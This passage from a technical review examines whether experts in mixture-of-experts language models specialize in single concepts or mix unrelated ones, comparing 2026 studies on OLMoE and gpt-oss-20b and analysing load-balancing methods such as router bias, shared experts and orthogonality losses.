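In the experiments with known languages or data sources, researchers could check which expert each one went to. Nobody has a list of the concepts in an ordinary language model's training text, so researchers must infer what an expert does from the tokens it processes. Two groups tried this in 2026 and reached seemingly opposed conclusions. Lasy and colleagues concluded that a typical expert serves many unrelated concepts, while Herbst and colleagues concluded that most experts have one narrow task that a short sentence can describe.

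### Two ways to share an expert

Some concepts must share an expert because text contains far more concepts than a layer has experts, but the concepts that share one could be related. Suppose a layer has two experts and a text contains four concepts: anatomy, diseases, program loops and code comments. Each expert has a recognizable domain if the router groups anatomy with diseases and loops with comments, but not if it groups anatomy with loops and diseases with comments.

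Lasy and colleagues argue for the superposed specialization hypothesis, which holds that each expert handles a collection of unrelated concepts. They call the alternative, that each expert handles related concepts, the domain specialization hypothesis. They give two reasons to expect superposed specialization.

Combining unrelated concepts in one expert could reduce interference, which occurs when concepts that use the same neurons are present together. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, while anatomy and program loops rarely do, so an expert could reuse its neurons for anatomy and loops with little interference. It is less clear that a router could exploit this. If each token goes to only one expert (k = 1), that expert processes everything in the token's vector, so the router cannot separate two concepts present in the same token. It can do so only with a larger k, such as the 8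 in OLMoE or the 4 in gpt-oss-20b.

Their other reason is load balancing over small batches, which spreads each subject over all the experts, as the experiments with different windows showed. Every expert then handles some code, some fiction and some medicine. But an expert could still have a single job across those subjects, such as processing commas.

### Counting the subjects behind each expert

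Lasy and colleagues tested their hypothesis on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, using SAE latents as stand-ins for fine-grained concepts. They started by measuring how much each latent helps an expert get selected. An expert's margin is its score minus the score it must beat to make the top k. A latent's contribution to the margin is roughly

contribution = latent's activation × rate at which the margin changes along the latent's direction

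For each expert, they averaged the positive contributions over tokens routed to it and subtracted the average over tokens that were not. This gave each expert a ranked list of latents. No latent could appear on more than one list, and the test used the top 20 from each.

A language model then described each latent, based on the text that activated it most, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert served a single domain, its 20 latents should all fall into one group. If they were a random draw from 50 groups of equal size, they should fall into an average of

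50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 groups.

The measured averages were 10.8 groups in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

These numbers are far from 1, but it was demanding to predict that each expert's list would fall in a single group, because a broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. In gpt-oss-20b, the lists for 32 experts contain 640 latents in total. If the algorithm sorted only these, the average group would have about 13 latents, too few to fill a list of 20.

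The measured averages are also hard to compare with chance. The chance figure of 16.6 assumes groups of equal size, and uneven groups would lower it because random draws would fall more often in the largest ones. If the group sizes followed Zipf's law, for example, the chance figure would be about 12.5, not much higher than the measured averages. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

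The count reveals little about how an expert's tokens are divided among concepts. An expert might get 80% of its tokens from medical text and still have a list with three medical latents and 17 others. The test gives no token shares, so it can't show whether an expert is concept-aligned. It also hides splitting, because each latent can appear on only one list, so a concept that depends on several experts is credited to one of them.

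The results provide some evidence about interference. If a router actively kept related concepts apart, each expert's list would be more varied than a random draw, and the count would be above the chance figure. Both averages are below it, unless the groups are even more uneven than in the Zipf example. Lasy and colleagues accept that experts keep some thematic coherence. If interference does separate related concepts, some stronger effect seems to keep them together.

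### Subjects, descriptions and hidden common threads

Lasy and colleagues also looked at broad subjects. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, legal documents and scientific papers, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert and source, they computed

preference = source's share of the expert's tokens / source's share of all tokens

Most preferences were close to 1 in the early, middle and late layers examined, although a few experts strongly favored code or arXiv papers. By comparison, the OLMoE expert that received nearly all arXiv text would have a preference of about 8 if loads were equal.

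So most experts in gpt-oss-20b don't specialize in one of these sources. But an expert with an easily described specialty, such as past-tense verbs, would also have a preference near 1 for most prose. The result is therefore stronger evidence that experts don't specialize in broad subjects than that they combine unrelated concepts.

Descriptions of individual experts suggest that some combine unrelated concepts. *RouterInterp* produces these descriptions by giving a language model examples for an expert's 45 most predictive latents and prompting it to describe when the router selects the expert. The description of one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

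Some of these varied tokens may have a shared task rather than a shared subject. Several examples for the expert that handles bruise-related tokens are pieces of longer specialist words, such as "bruis", "abras" and "haemat", and the brand-name endings are word pieces too. Handling fragments of uncommon terms might describe much of this expert's work, though not the code. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that mean similar things or tokens that need similar processing. Their method clusters tokens by meaning, so it would count the second kind of expert as a mixture.

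### Cleaner neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues started with neurons. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX subscripts, function calls in code and words in capitals. Their method, k-sparse probing, tests how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. (This k is unrelated to the k in top-k routing.)

For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between the examples and the other tokens, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They scored the classifier on held-out tokens with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real examples it finds. For each concept, they reported the score of the best layer in a dense model, or of the best expert in any layer of an MoE model.

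With a single neuron, the MoE models often came close to a perfect F1, while the dense models scored noticeably lower and needed more neurons to match them. OLMoE also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts had cleaner neurons. For example, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

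Part of this advantage may come from the procedure. The best result for OLMoE is chosen from 1,024 experts and the best for OLMo-7B from only 32 layers, so OLMoE has more chances of a high score. The probes for each expert also used only the tokens that the router had sent to it, and Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the examples before this filter but not after it. If 95% of an expert's remaining tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.97. A high score would then reflect good sorting by the router, not a clean neuron. The filter was reasonable for their purpose, since an expert processes only the tokens it receives, but it makes the comparison with dense models less direct.

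Even if each neuron represents a single concept, an expert can still combine unrelated concepts, since each expert in OLMoE has about a thousand neurons. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are nonetheless coherent because the router sends each one a family of related inputs. Lasy and colleagues dispute that the router does this.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label experts. They ran 2 million tokens of varied text, in 32-token snippets, through OLMoE and two other models. For each expert, they measured its impact on each token as the size of its output vector multiplied by its router weight, and kept the 40 snippets with the highest peak impact. They gave the labeling model 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and it generated a label of 3 to 12 words.

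A scoring model then received the label, ten more of the top snippets, and ten snippets from other experts in the same layer, and judged which snippets fit the label. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B often had scores above 0.9. The labels include closing LaTeX brackets, completing terms from role-playing games, and predicting place names in Iranian administrative geography.

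They also tested whether the labels predict behavior on new text. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they used only the label to write 20 prompts, each with a word that should trigger the expert and a word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the promoted word. On prompts written for other experts, it didn't run at all in 80% of cases.

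These figures are less striking than they look. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking among the top eight contributors mostly means that the router selected the expert. An expert with an average load is inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so an absence rate of 80% is about what we'd expect from a random expert. But the router did consistently select experts on prompts that matched their labels, which is informative. The labels therefore describe text that the experts handle, though not necessarily most of it.

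### Where the two results conflict

Lasy and colleagues reran this labeling method in their own evaluation and got an average F1 of only 0.31 on OLMoE, where Herbst and colleagues had mostly found 0.8 or more. The method Lasy and colleagues developed scored 0.60. On gpt-oss-20b, the earlier method scored 0.38 and theirs scored 0.49.

The mix of test examples explains some of the drop. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of matching and non-matching snippets, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 matching and 85 non-matching. A scorer that accepts 80% of the matching snippets and 20% of the others would have an F1 of 0.80 with the even mix but about 0.55 with the uneven one, because the uneven mix has proportionally more non-matching snippets to accept by mistake. Lasy and colleagues also told their scorer to reject snippets that merely shared a word or topic with the description.

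The choice of positive examples matters more for the dispute. In OLMoE, an average expert processes about 250,000 of 2 million tokens. The 40 snippets that Herbst and colleagues kept contain at most 1,280 tokens, about half a percent of that expert's tokens. Lasy and colleagues drew their examples from any text in which the expert ran. A label can accurately describe the text an expert responds to most strongly but fail to describe most of the text it processes.

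Herbst and colleagues report one failure in which the label for an OLMoE expert in layer 11 described predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The other snippets included "An" before "swers", "j" before "ungle", and a drive letter before a colon. The label had perfect precision but found only 30% of the positive snippets. We could say that this expert combines abbreviations, split words and file paths, or that it has the single function of completing text that starts with a letter or two.

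The conflict shrinks further once we separate the tokens an expert receives from the tokens it promotes. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared each set of tokens with the layer's average, scoring it from 0 for a match to 1 for nothing in common.

| OLMoE expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
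|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Completes role-playing game terms | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Detects pieces of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket and game experts receive a nearly average mix of tokens but promote unusual ones, so they would tend to look like mixtures in an analysis of inputs but like specialists in an analysis of outputs. However, the measure ignores context, counting an "and" in a game manual the same as an "and" in a novel, so the game expert's input may be more coherent than its score indicates.

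Herbst and colleagues take the higher scores with 5,000 clusters as evidence that experts have narrow tasks instead of broad domains. This evidence is weak because splitting a category into finer ones can raise this kind of score but never lower it. Their finer clusters don't exactly subdivide the coarser ones, but the tendency should be similar. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence against broad domains.

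Researchers still disagree about how much of an expert's work its label covers. Lasy and colleagues point out that finding an expert for a language or a task shows that the expert takes part in it, but doesn't rule out that the expert does other things too. Herbst and colleagues themselves say that experts are not entirely monosemantic. The evidence so far is consistent with experts often having a recognizable main task, at least where their influence is greatest, while also doing much that the task doesn't describe.

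### Toy models that define specialization by features

Chaudhari and colleagues studied this question in models small enough to inspect completely. Each input is a list of numbers, most of them zero, and each number stands for one feature. An expert compresses the list into a few dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it.

One study compared a dense model with 20 dimensions to MoE models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts had less superposition, which is the overlap between features that share dimensions. The dense model represented more features and reconstructed the input slightly better at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

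They define specialization without reference to load. An expert specializes in a feature if it receives the inputs that contain only that feature and represents the feature with relatively little overlap. In 100 models with ten experts each, started from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more. Experts with one clean feature ran on 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs that contained the feature, and 67.2% of inputs that contained only that feature.

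When Chaudhari and colleagues instead initialized each router with a set of features assigned to each expert, the last figure rose to 100%, so much of the specialization can come from the initialization. They also took average usage close to 10% as a sign of balanced load, but with k = 1 the average over ten experts is always 10%, however unevenly the experts are used.

The paper is unclear about whether its models were trained with a balancing loss. It says both that the overlap experiments added the Switch balancing loss at a weight of 0.01 and that they deliberately left it out. A later set of experiments used this loss, but the paper's list of limitations says the study used no balancing losses. The paper doesn't say whether the specialization experiments used one.

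Even a clear result from these models couldn't show whether load balancing makes experts combine unrelated concepts. All features were equally common and differed only in importance, so equal loads wouldn't have forced the models to split common features across experts or group rare ones in one expert. The features were also independent, so no two were more closely related than any others. Lasy and colleagues add that an expert could represent each of its features cleanly even if those features were unrelated.

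### Routing that topics do not explain

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about interpreting routing at all. Tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, but they found that tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same ones. Understanding the experts therefore requires understanding the model's internal vectors, which remains difficult even in dense models. The paper describes three cases where routing was counterintuitive.

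In one experiment, researchers ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that did 80% of the processing. Solutions to the same question by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. Two solutions to the same question by the same model shared clearly more.

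The writer's style evidently mattered about as much as the question. This is a problem for the idea that experts track mathematical content, but less of a problem if they handle grammar, formatting or turns of phrase. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets were. If the experts were used nearly evenly, each set would contain about 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67% on the same measure.

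A model called Ling-mini used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in certain pairs, even though the prompts were different. Once it started to answer, expert usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and it was not possible to tell from the prompts which would happen. Studies that run a model only on prompts can therefore miss much of what its experts do.

In the last case, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts in the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b. Wang and colleagues removed all but the 12 most active of 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%, but the removed experts mattered a great deal for the model's answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the deep layers were preparing for the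 fixed opening of the model's replies, regardless of the prompt. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, a model without that kind of structured reasoning, didn't show a comparable effect.

These results don't directly contradict the labels that Herbst and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues mostly compared expert usage over whole sequences. Two texts can have similar average usage over thousands of tokens even if each expert has a precise function. But the cases show that an expert's role can depend on what the model is about to write, which a list of input topics would not capture.

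Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that single experts combine unrelated concepts and look for meaning in sequences of experts instead. They recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens. Tokens with identical sequences tended to have related meanings. One sequence's tokens included "Exhibition", "Showcase" and Chinese words for exhibition, and another's included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

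With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so we would expect tokens that share a path to be very similar. To check what they had in common, Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't, then clustered the tokens by each part. At least 95% of the groups made sense either way. But groups based on the part that doesn't affect the scores mostly repeated the same token, with 1.1 distinct tokens in a sample of ten, compared with 4.3 for groups based on the part that does. The router seems to respond to meaning, but a single choice of expert carries too little information about meaning to identify one concept.

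### Balancing is one of several possible causes

These studies all examine language models after training, so they can't establish why experts mix concepts. The suspected causes are all present in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Both models were trained with a balancing penalty, have far fewer experts than there are concepts, and have experts that must fit many concepts into limited space. OLMoE has twice as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b and slightly fewer groups per expert, as we might expect if a shortage of experts caused the mixing. But the two models also differ in their data, their SAEs and the depth of the layer tested.

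A shortage of experts explains why concepts share an expert, but not why unrelated concepts do. Unrelated concepts may end up together just because nothing separated them, since the router's first division of tokens is partly accidental and tends to reinforce itself. Load balancing and interference might also contribute. Lasy and colleagues list the effect of balancing losses among their open questions.

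Of the experiments that vary balancing itself, *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) is the most direct. It measures how much the choice of expert reveals about which of seven domains a text comes from. Each increase in the weight of the balancing penalty made loads more even and reduced this information. Methods that balance with a bias kept more of the information and achieved more even loads, so even loads alone don't seem to explain the loss. Together with the trade-off between purity and even use that Falke and colleagues found in small windows, this is good evidence that a balancing penalty can weaken the link between experts and domains.

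A load-balancing penalty could spread medicine over all the experts and still leave each with a narrow task, such as drug names or anatomical terms. The spread of a domain across experts therefore doesn't show whether each expert combines unrelated fine-grained concepts. The artificial sources that Candocia and colleagues used don't settle the question either, because there were fewer sources than experts.

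A controlled comparison would need data in which the concepts and their relationships are known. Suppose a dataset has 50 topics with ten concepts each, and a layer has 50 experts. Every expert has to handle about ten concepts, but the router could give each topic its own expert. This arrangement balances the load if all topics are equally common, but not if their frequencies follow Zipf's law. Training on both versions of the dataset with the same load-balancing penalty would hold the number of concepts per expert constant and show whether unequal topic frequencies make balancing harmful.

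The same setup could separate the other causes:

| Suspected cause | What to vary | What to keep the same | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Penalty weight and window | Number and size of experts | Weaker or wider balancing leaves fewer topics per expert |
| Too few experts | Number of experts, from below 50 to above 500 | Penalty and size of each expert | More experts means fewer concepts in each |
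| Interference | How often two concepts occur on the same token, with k of at least 2 | Frequency of each concept | Concepts that often occur together move to different experts |

A control that guarantees each expert a small minimum number of tokens and otherwise leaves the loads free would be better than one without any balancing, whose experts might collapse. Each condition would also need several runs from different random starting points to show how much of the mixing is due to chance.

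The main outcomes should be the share of each expert's tokens that comes from its most common topic and the number of topics it serves compared with a random shuffle. Load statistics alone are not enough to show whether experts specialize by topic. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) compares several training methods on mixtures of tasks, and the method with the most even loads did not produce the purest experts. Prediction loss should also be measured, since a model could divide topics more purely and still predict less well.

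A partial test could use less compute by reusing existing models. Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the balancing window, and researchers could apply Lasy and colleagues' group count to both models in a pair. If narrow windows make experts combine unrelated concepts, the model with the narrower window should have the higher count. Each model would need its own SAE, so the researchers would have to repeat the SAE training several times to check that any difference came from the experts rather than from variation between SAE runs.

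## Balancing by router bias and by losses that reward distinct experts

Loss-free balancing evens out expert loads without adding a term to the training loss. Removing the balancing penalty might help experts specialize, because the penalty can weaken the link between experts and domains. But the method is still designed to equalize loads. Other methods keep a balancing penalty and add losses that push experts apart, and some methods from 2026 are designed to equalize something other than each expert's token count.

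### How the bias changes after each batch

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced the method. Each expert i has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router adds the bias to the expert's score sᵢ when it selects experts, but leaves it out when it weights their outputs:

selected experts = the k experts with the highest sᵢ(x) + bᵢ

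y = Σ sᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the selected experts

In the main experiments, a sigmoid function turns each expert's score into a number between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax weights, these scores don't have to add up to one. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received, compares the count with the average c̄, and moves the bias by a fixed step u, usually 0.001:

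bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Suppose a layer has four experts, with k = 1 and all biases at zero. A batch of 1,000 tokens averages 250 tokens per expert.

| Expert | Tokens received | Average minus tokens received | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | −300 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.001 |

Experts 3 and 4 get the same increase, although expert 4 is further below the average. Suppose a token in the next batch has scores of 0.6000 for expert 1 and 0.5985 for expert 3, and lower scores for the others. The router would select expert 1 without the biases, but adding them gives 0.5990 and 0.5995, so it selects expert 3. Expert 3's output is still weighted by its original score of 0.5985.

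A token with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 stays with expert 1 for now. But if the loads did not change, the gap between the two biases would grow by 0.002 per batch, and after about 300 batches this token would move too.

The router uses counts from earlier batches because the current batch's counts would leak information about later tokens. With a step size of u = 0.0001, the loads were slow to even out, and with u = 0.01, the biases fluctuated late in training. Making the step proportional to the imbalance gave slightly more even loads but did not improve predictions.

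### The target is still equal load

The bias has no gradient, so only the main loss trains the router. A penalty changes a busy expert's row in the router matrix, but a bias only shifts the expert's score by the same amount for every token.

However, the biases stop changing only when every expert has an average load, so concepts with unequal frequencies cause the same problem as before. If the four concepts that account for 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of tokens each have their own expert, the first expert's bias falls after every batch and the other three biases rise. This continues until enough tokens of the most common concept have moved to other experts to equalize the loads, which spreads that concept over at least three experts.

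The bias is stricter than a typical penalty. A model trained with a penalty can keep one expert per concept if doing so lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. With loss-free balancing, the bias keeps growing for as long as the imbalance lasts, so no improvement in prediction is large enough to preserve that arrangement. Sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 1 between two experts' biases outweighs any difference in their scores. At 0.002 per batch, the gap reaches 1 after 500 batches, and the smaller of DeepSeek's two test models trained for 40,000.

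Loss-free balancing also has the same ideal solution as BASE layers, which use an auction to find the equal-load assignment with the highest total score. Suppose the biases settle at values that make the loads exactly equal. Each token goes to the experts with the highest sums of score and bias, so no other assignment has a higher total of scores and biases. Every equal-load assignment uses each bias the same number of times, so the biases add the same amount to all of these assignments. The router's assignment therefore has the highest total score of any with equal loads. As with BASE layers, the router has no information about whether moving a token to another expert makes the prediction worse.

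The damage may be limited because the bias doesn't affect the output weights. If a token moves to an expert for which it scores only 0.1, that expert's output is multiplied by 0.1, and the token trains the expert weakly. An expert for a rare concept could fill its load with common tokens that hardly affect it. In the terms of the 2017 penalties, the experts would have equal load but unequal importance. This protection is weaker in models that rescale the selected weights to add up to one, and rescaling removes it entirely when k = 1. The 2024 experiments measured prediction and load but not what the experts specialized in, so they don't show how much this protection helps.

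### Results since 2024

The original experiments compared the bias with a penalty weighted at 0.001. Both models had 64 routed experts with k = 6, plus two shared experts.

| Model and training tokens | Method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 100 billion | Penalty | 9.56 | 72% |
| | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3B, 200 billion | Penalty | 7.97 | 52% |
| | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

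The bias improves balance greatly but prediction only slightly. It lowers the loss by about 0.006 for both models, and this gain nearly vanished when the researchers used softmax instead of sigmoid scores (perplexity of 9.599 compared with 9.604). The paper also defines its penalty over a single sequence but updates the bias from the whole batch. DeepSeek later found that models trained with a batch-wide penalty predicted as well as those trained with the bias, so much of the gain may come from measuring balance over the whole batch.

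Later comparisons have been less favorable to router bias. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained more than 2,000 language models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. They tried penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.0001, each with and without a bias step of 0.001, so they never tested the bias alone. With up to 128 experts, no setting was clearly best. Above 128, the bias made predictions worse, and the busiest expert's overload grew sharply with the number of experts.

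They suspect that a step of 0.001 is too coarse for so many experts. If the scores come from a softmax over 1,024 experts, they average about 0.001, so one update is as large as the average score. Sigmoid scores don't shrink as experts are added. Training was also short. Under their rule of 20 tokens per active parameter, the models with 50 million active parameters trained for only about 1,000 steps. The finding is a good reason to adjust the step size to the number of experts, but loss-free balancing can still work with many experts. The model that Jin and colleagues trained with 768 experts per layer reached healthy load statistics with it.

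Two other papers used loss-free balancing as a baseline. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* reports that a 10.3-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3% on seven tests with the bias and 66.3% with a standard penalty. A smaller model also did worse with the bias. The paper suggests that small batches may be the reason, but the larger model's bias run used a bigger batch and still scored lower than the penalty run. Chen and colleagues found that the bias did slightly worse than a Switch-style penalty on two tests and slightly better or about the same on a third. Researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods, so these results are weak evidence against the bias, but they suggest that removing the penalty's gradient brings no reliable gain in quality.

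The case for the bias is somewhat stronger for specialization, because biases preserved more of the link between experts and domains than penalties did in the feedback-control experiments described earlier.

### Shared experts

DeepSeek's models also have shared experts, which run on every token without being selected by the router:

y = Σ Eⱼ(x) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) over the selected routed experts

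Shared experts are meant to handle the common processing that every token needs, such as basic grammar. Without a shared expert, each routed expert has to learn this processing separately, which leaves fewer of its parameters for something more specific.

A shared expert doesn't change the routed experts' loads, because each token that passes through it still goes to k routed experts. If a common concept makes up 13% of the text, it makes up 13% of the routed assignments with or without a shared expert, and balancing spreads it over the same number of routed experts. But a shared expert can reduce how much those experts have to learn about the concept. If the shared expert already handles the concept well, a routed expert that receives some of its tokens can contribute little to them and keep most of its capacity for other concepts.

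There is little evidence that shared experts absorb common content. Li describes this as the purpose of the design, which does not show that it happens. A direct test would compare how much the routed experts contribute on very common tokens in models with and without a shared expert.

Most of the evidence suggests that shared experts do not improve prediction. Li, Rothermel and colleagues tested shared experts of three sizes, shrinking the routed computation to compensate. Prediction was about the same or slightly worse in every configuration. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues also found a small loss in quality when developing OLMoE, while other researchers have called shared experts essential.

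One possible reason for the loss is that a shared expert reduces the router's choices. With 64 experts and k = 8, if one of the eight is always the same expert, the router chooses seven from the remaining 63, and the number of possible expert sets falls by 87.5%.

Developers may still want shared experts for speed. Li points out that a GPU can run the shared expert while it waits for tokens to travel to and from routed experts on other GPUs. A model's use of shared experts is therefore not evidence that they improve specialization.

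### Rewarding experts for being different

Neither a bias nor a shared expert directly rewards the routed experts for differing from one another. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, add two losses that do, while keeping the balancing penalty:

L = L_main + α · L_balance + β · L_orthogonality + γ · L_variance

The orthogonality loss acts on the outputs of experts that run on the same token. If a and b are the output vectors of two selected experts, the projection of a onto b is the part of a that points along b:

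projection of a onto b = (a · b / b · b) b

The loss penalizes these projections for every pair of selected experts on every token. For example, if a = (3, 1) and b = (2, 0), the projection is (3, 0), so most of a lies along b. If a = (0, 1) instead, the projection is zero because the two experts' outputs are orthogonal.

The variance loss acts on the router. With n experts, if sᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives expert j, and s̄ⱼ is that expert's average weight over the batch, then

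L_variance = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

Because of the minus sign, training lowers this loss by making each expert's weight vary more from token to token. An expert with a weight of 0.5 on every token adds nothing to the sum. If its weight is instead 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, its average is still 0.5, but each token adds 0.25. Routing can therefore become more decisive without becoming less balanced.

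A balancing penalty has only a weak effect on tokens that the router assigns decisively, so the variance loss should also make existing assignments harder to change. This would help if the experts already matched concepts, but it would also preserve an arbitrary division of tokens among them.

### What the added losses did

Guo and colleagues tested the losses by fine-tuning three existing models with about 16 billion parameters each, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight. They compared their method with a standard penalty, loss-free balancing and two other methods on 11 benchmarks, and it scored highest in most comparisons. On school mathematics (GSM8K), for example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 50.9%, compared with 44.8% using the standard penalty, and Moonlight scored 87.6%, compared with 82.3%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, Moonlight scored slightly lower, at 34.9% compared with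 36.1%.

Adding the two losses reduced expert overlap, a measure of how far different experts handle the same tokens, by up to 45%, to below 0.3. The ablations, which removed one or more losses at a time, gave the following pattern:

| Losses added to the main loss | Expert overlap | Benchmark results |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing only | Highest of these four | Worst |
| Balancing and variance | Lower | Better |
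| Balancing and orthogonality | Second lowest | Better |
| All three | Lowest | Best |

The new losses barely changed the loads. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, when training included the balancing penalty, the busiest expert ended with about 3.5 times the average load, with or without the new losses. Without the penalty, it ended with about 7.1 times the average.

Models fine-tuned without any of the three losses also did better on the benchmarks than models fine-tuned with balancing alone. This suggests that the penalty did some harm during fine-tuning, when the experts had already learned from a lot of text and were at less risk of starvation. Guo and colleagues also conclude that balancing made the experts more alike, but their figures for two measures of distinctness are higher with balancing than without it. These measures are how well the experts' tokens form separate clusters and how much the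 routing weights vary.

Their argument that balance and specialization are compatible also proves less than it seems to. It relies on the fact that we can always divide a set of tokens into equal groups that don't overlap, but those groups need not follow the boundaries between concepts. In the four-concept example, every equal division leaves at least two experts with a mixture of concepts.

Distinct experts are not necessarily concept-aligned. In the earlier example, an expert for anatomy and program loops and another for diseases and code comments would share no tokens, but both would be polysemantic. The orthogonality loss compares only experts that run on the same token, so it does nothing when k = 1 and does not directly constrain two experts that never run together.

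Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that pushing for uniform expert use makes routing inconsistent during training, so the model wastes capacity by learning the same knowledge in several experts. Their balancing loss instead trains the router to preserve similarities between tokens, so that similar tokens consistently go to the same experts. With this loss, training converged 36% faster than with a popular balancing loss, and the experts were less redundant.

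Routing similar tokens together more directly addresses which concepts share an expert. A router that does this should tend to group anatomy with diseases and loops with code comments, provided the model's token vectors reflect those relationships. But if similar tokens are too frequent for one expert, the router must still split them up to keep the loads equal.

### Equalizing weights, groups or losses

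Three methods from 2026 differ mainly in what they try to make equal.

| Method | What it tries to equalize | Standard balancing penalty | Evidence on specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ-balancing | Each expert's average router weight | Replaced | How tokens from six sources are distributed among experts |
| Hierarchical balancing | The load on groups of experts | Kept | Similarity between experts, and attention maps for images |
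| Distributionally robust training | The prediction loss associated with each expert | Kept | Links between experts and six domains |

φ-balancing uses a running average mᵢ of each expert's average router weight Pᵢ. After each batch, the average becomes (1 − η)mᵢ + ηPᵢ, and a function of it acts as the expert's price. In the version that worked best, the price is log mᵢ + 1, and the penalty is

L = α · N · Σ Pᵢ · (log mᵢ + 1)

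The Switch loss uses the load fᵢ where this formula has the price. The logarithm in the price puts relatively more pressure on rarely used experts. Suppose four experts have 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of both the weight and the load. In the Switch loss, the gap between the two least-used experts is 0.04, or 6% of the 0.67 gap between the most and least used. With logarithms, the gaps are 0.85 and 3.15, so the ratio is 27%. φ-balancing therefore pushes harder than the Switch loss to send other tokens to experts for rare concepts.

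Chen and colleagues found that the logarithmic price gave lower prediction loss than a price equal to mᵢ (3.084 versus 3.098) and much more even usage. The method also beat the Switch-style penalty and loss-free balancing at every model size they tried, up to 986 million active parameters.

The method was designed to balance expert usage over all of the training data, but it worked best with η, the current batch's weight in the running average, between 0.6 and 0.7. At η = 0.65, the current batch supplies 65% of the average, the previous batch 23%, and the one before that 8%, so in practice the method measured balance over two or three batches.

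Across eight experts in two layers, tokens from individual sources, such as arXiv, books and code, were more clearly concentrated on particular experts under φ-balancing than under the Switch-style penalty, while loads were mildly uneven. As with OLMoE's arXiv expert, these figures don't show what share of an expert's tokens comes from a given source.

In *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) address the hardware reason for balancing by dividing the experts into groups, one per device. The router selects the same number of experts from each group for every token, so every device receives the same number of assignments. In principle, loads could still differ widely within a group, and an expert for a common concept could share a device with several for rare ones. But the method keeps the standard balancing penalty on individual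 experts, which discourages such differences.

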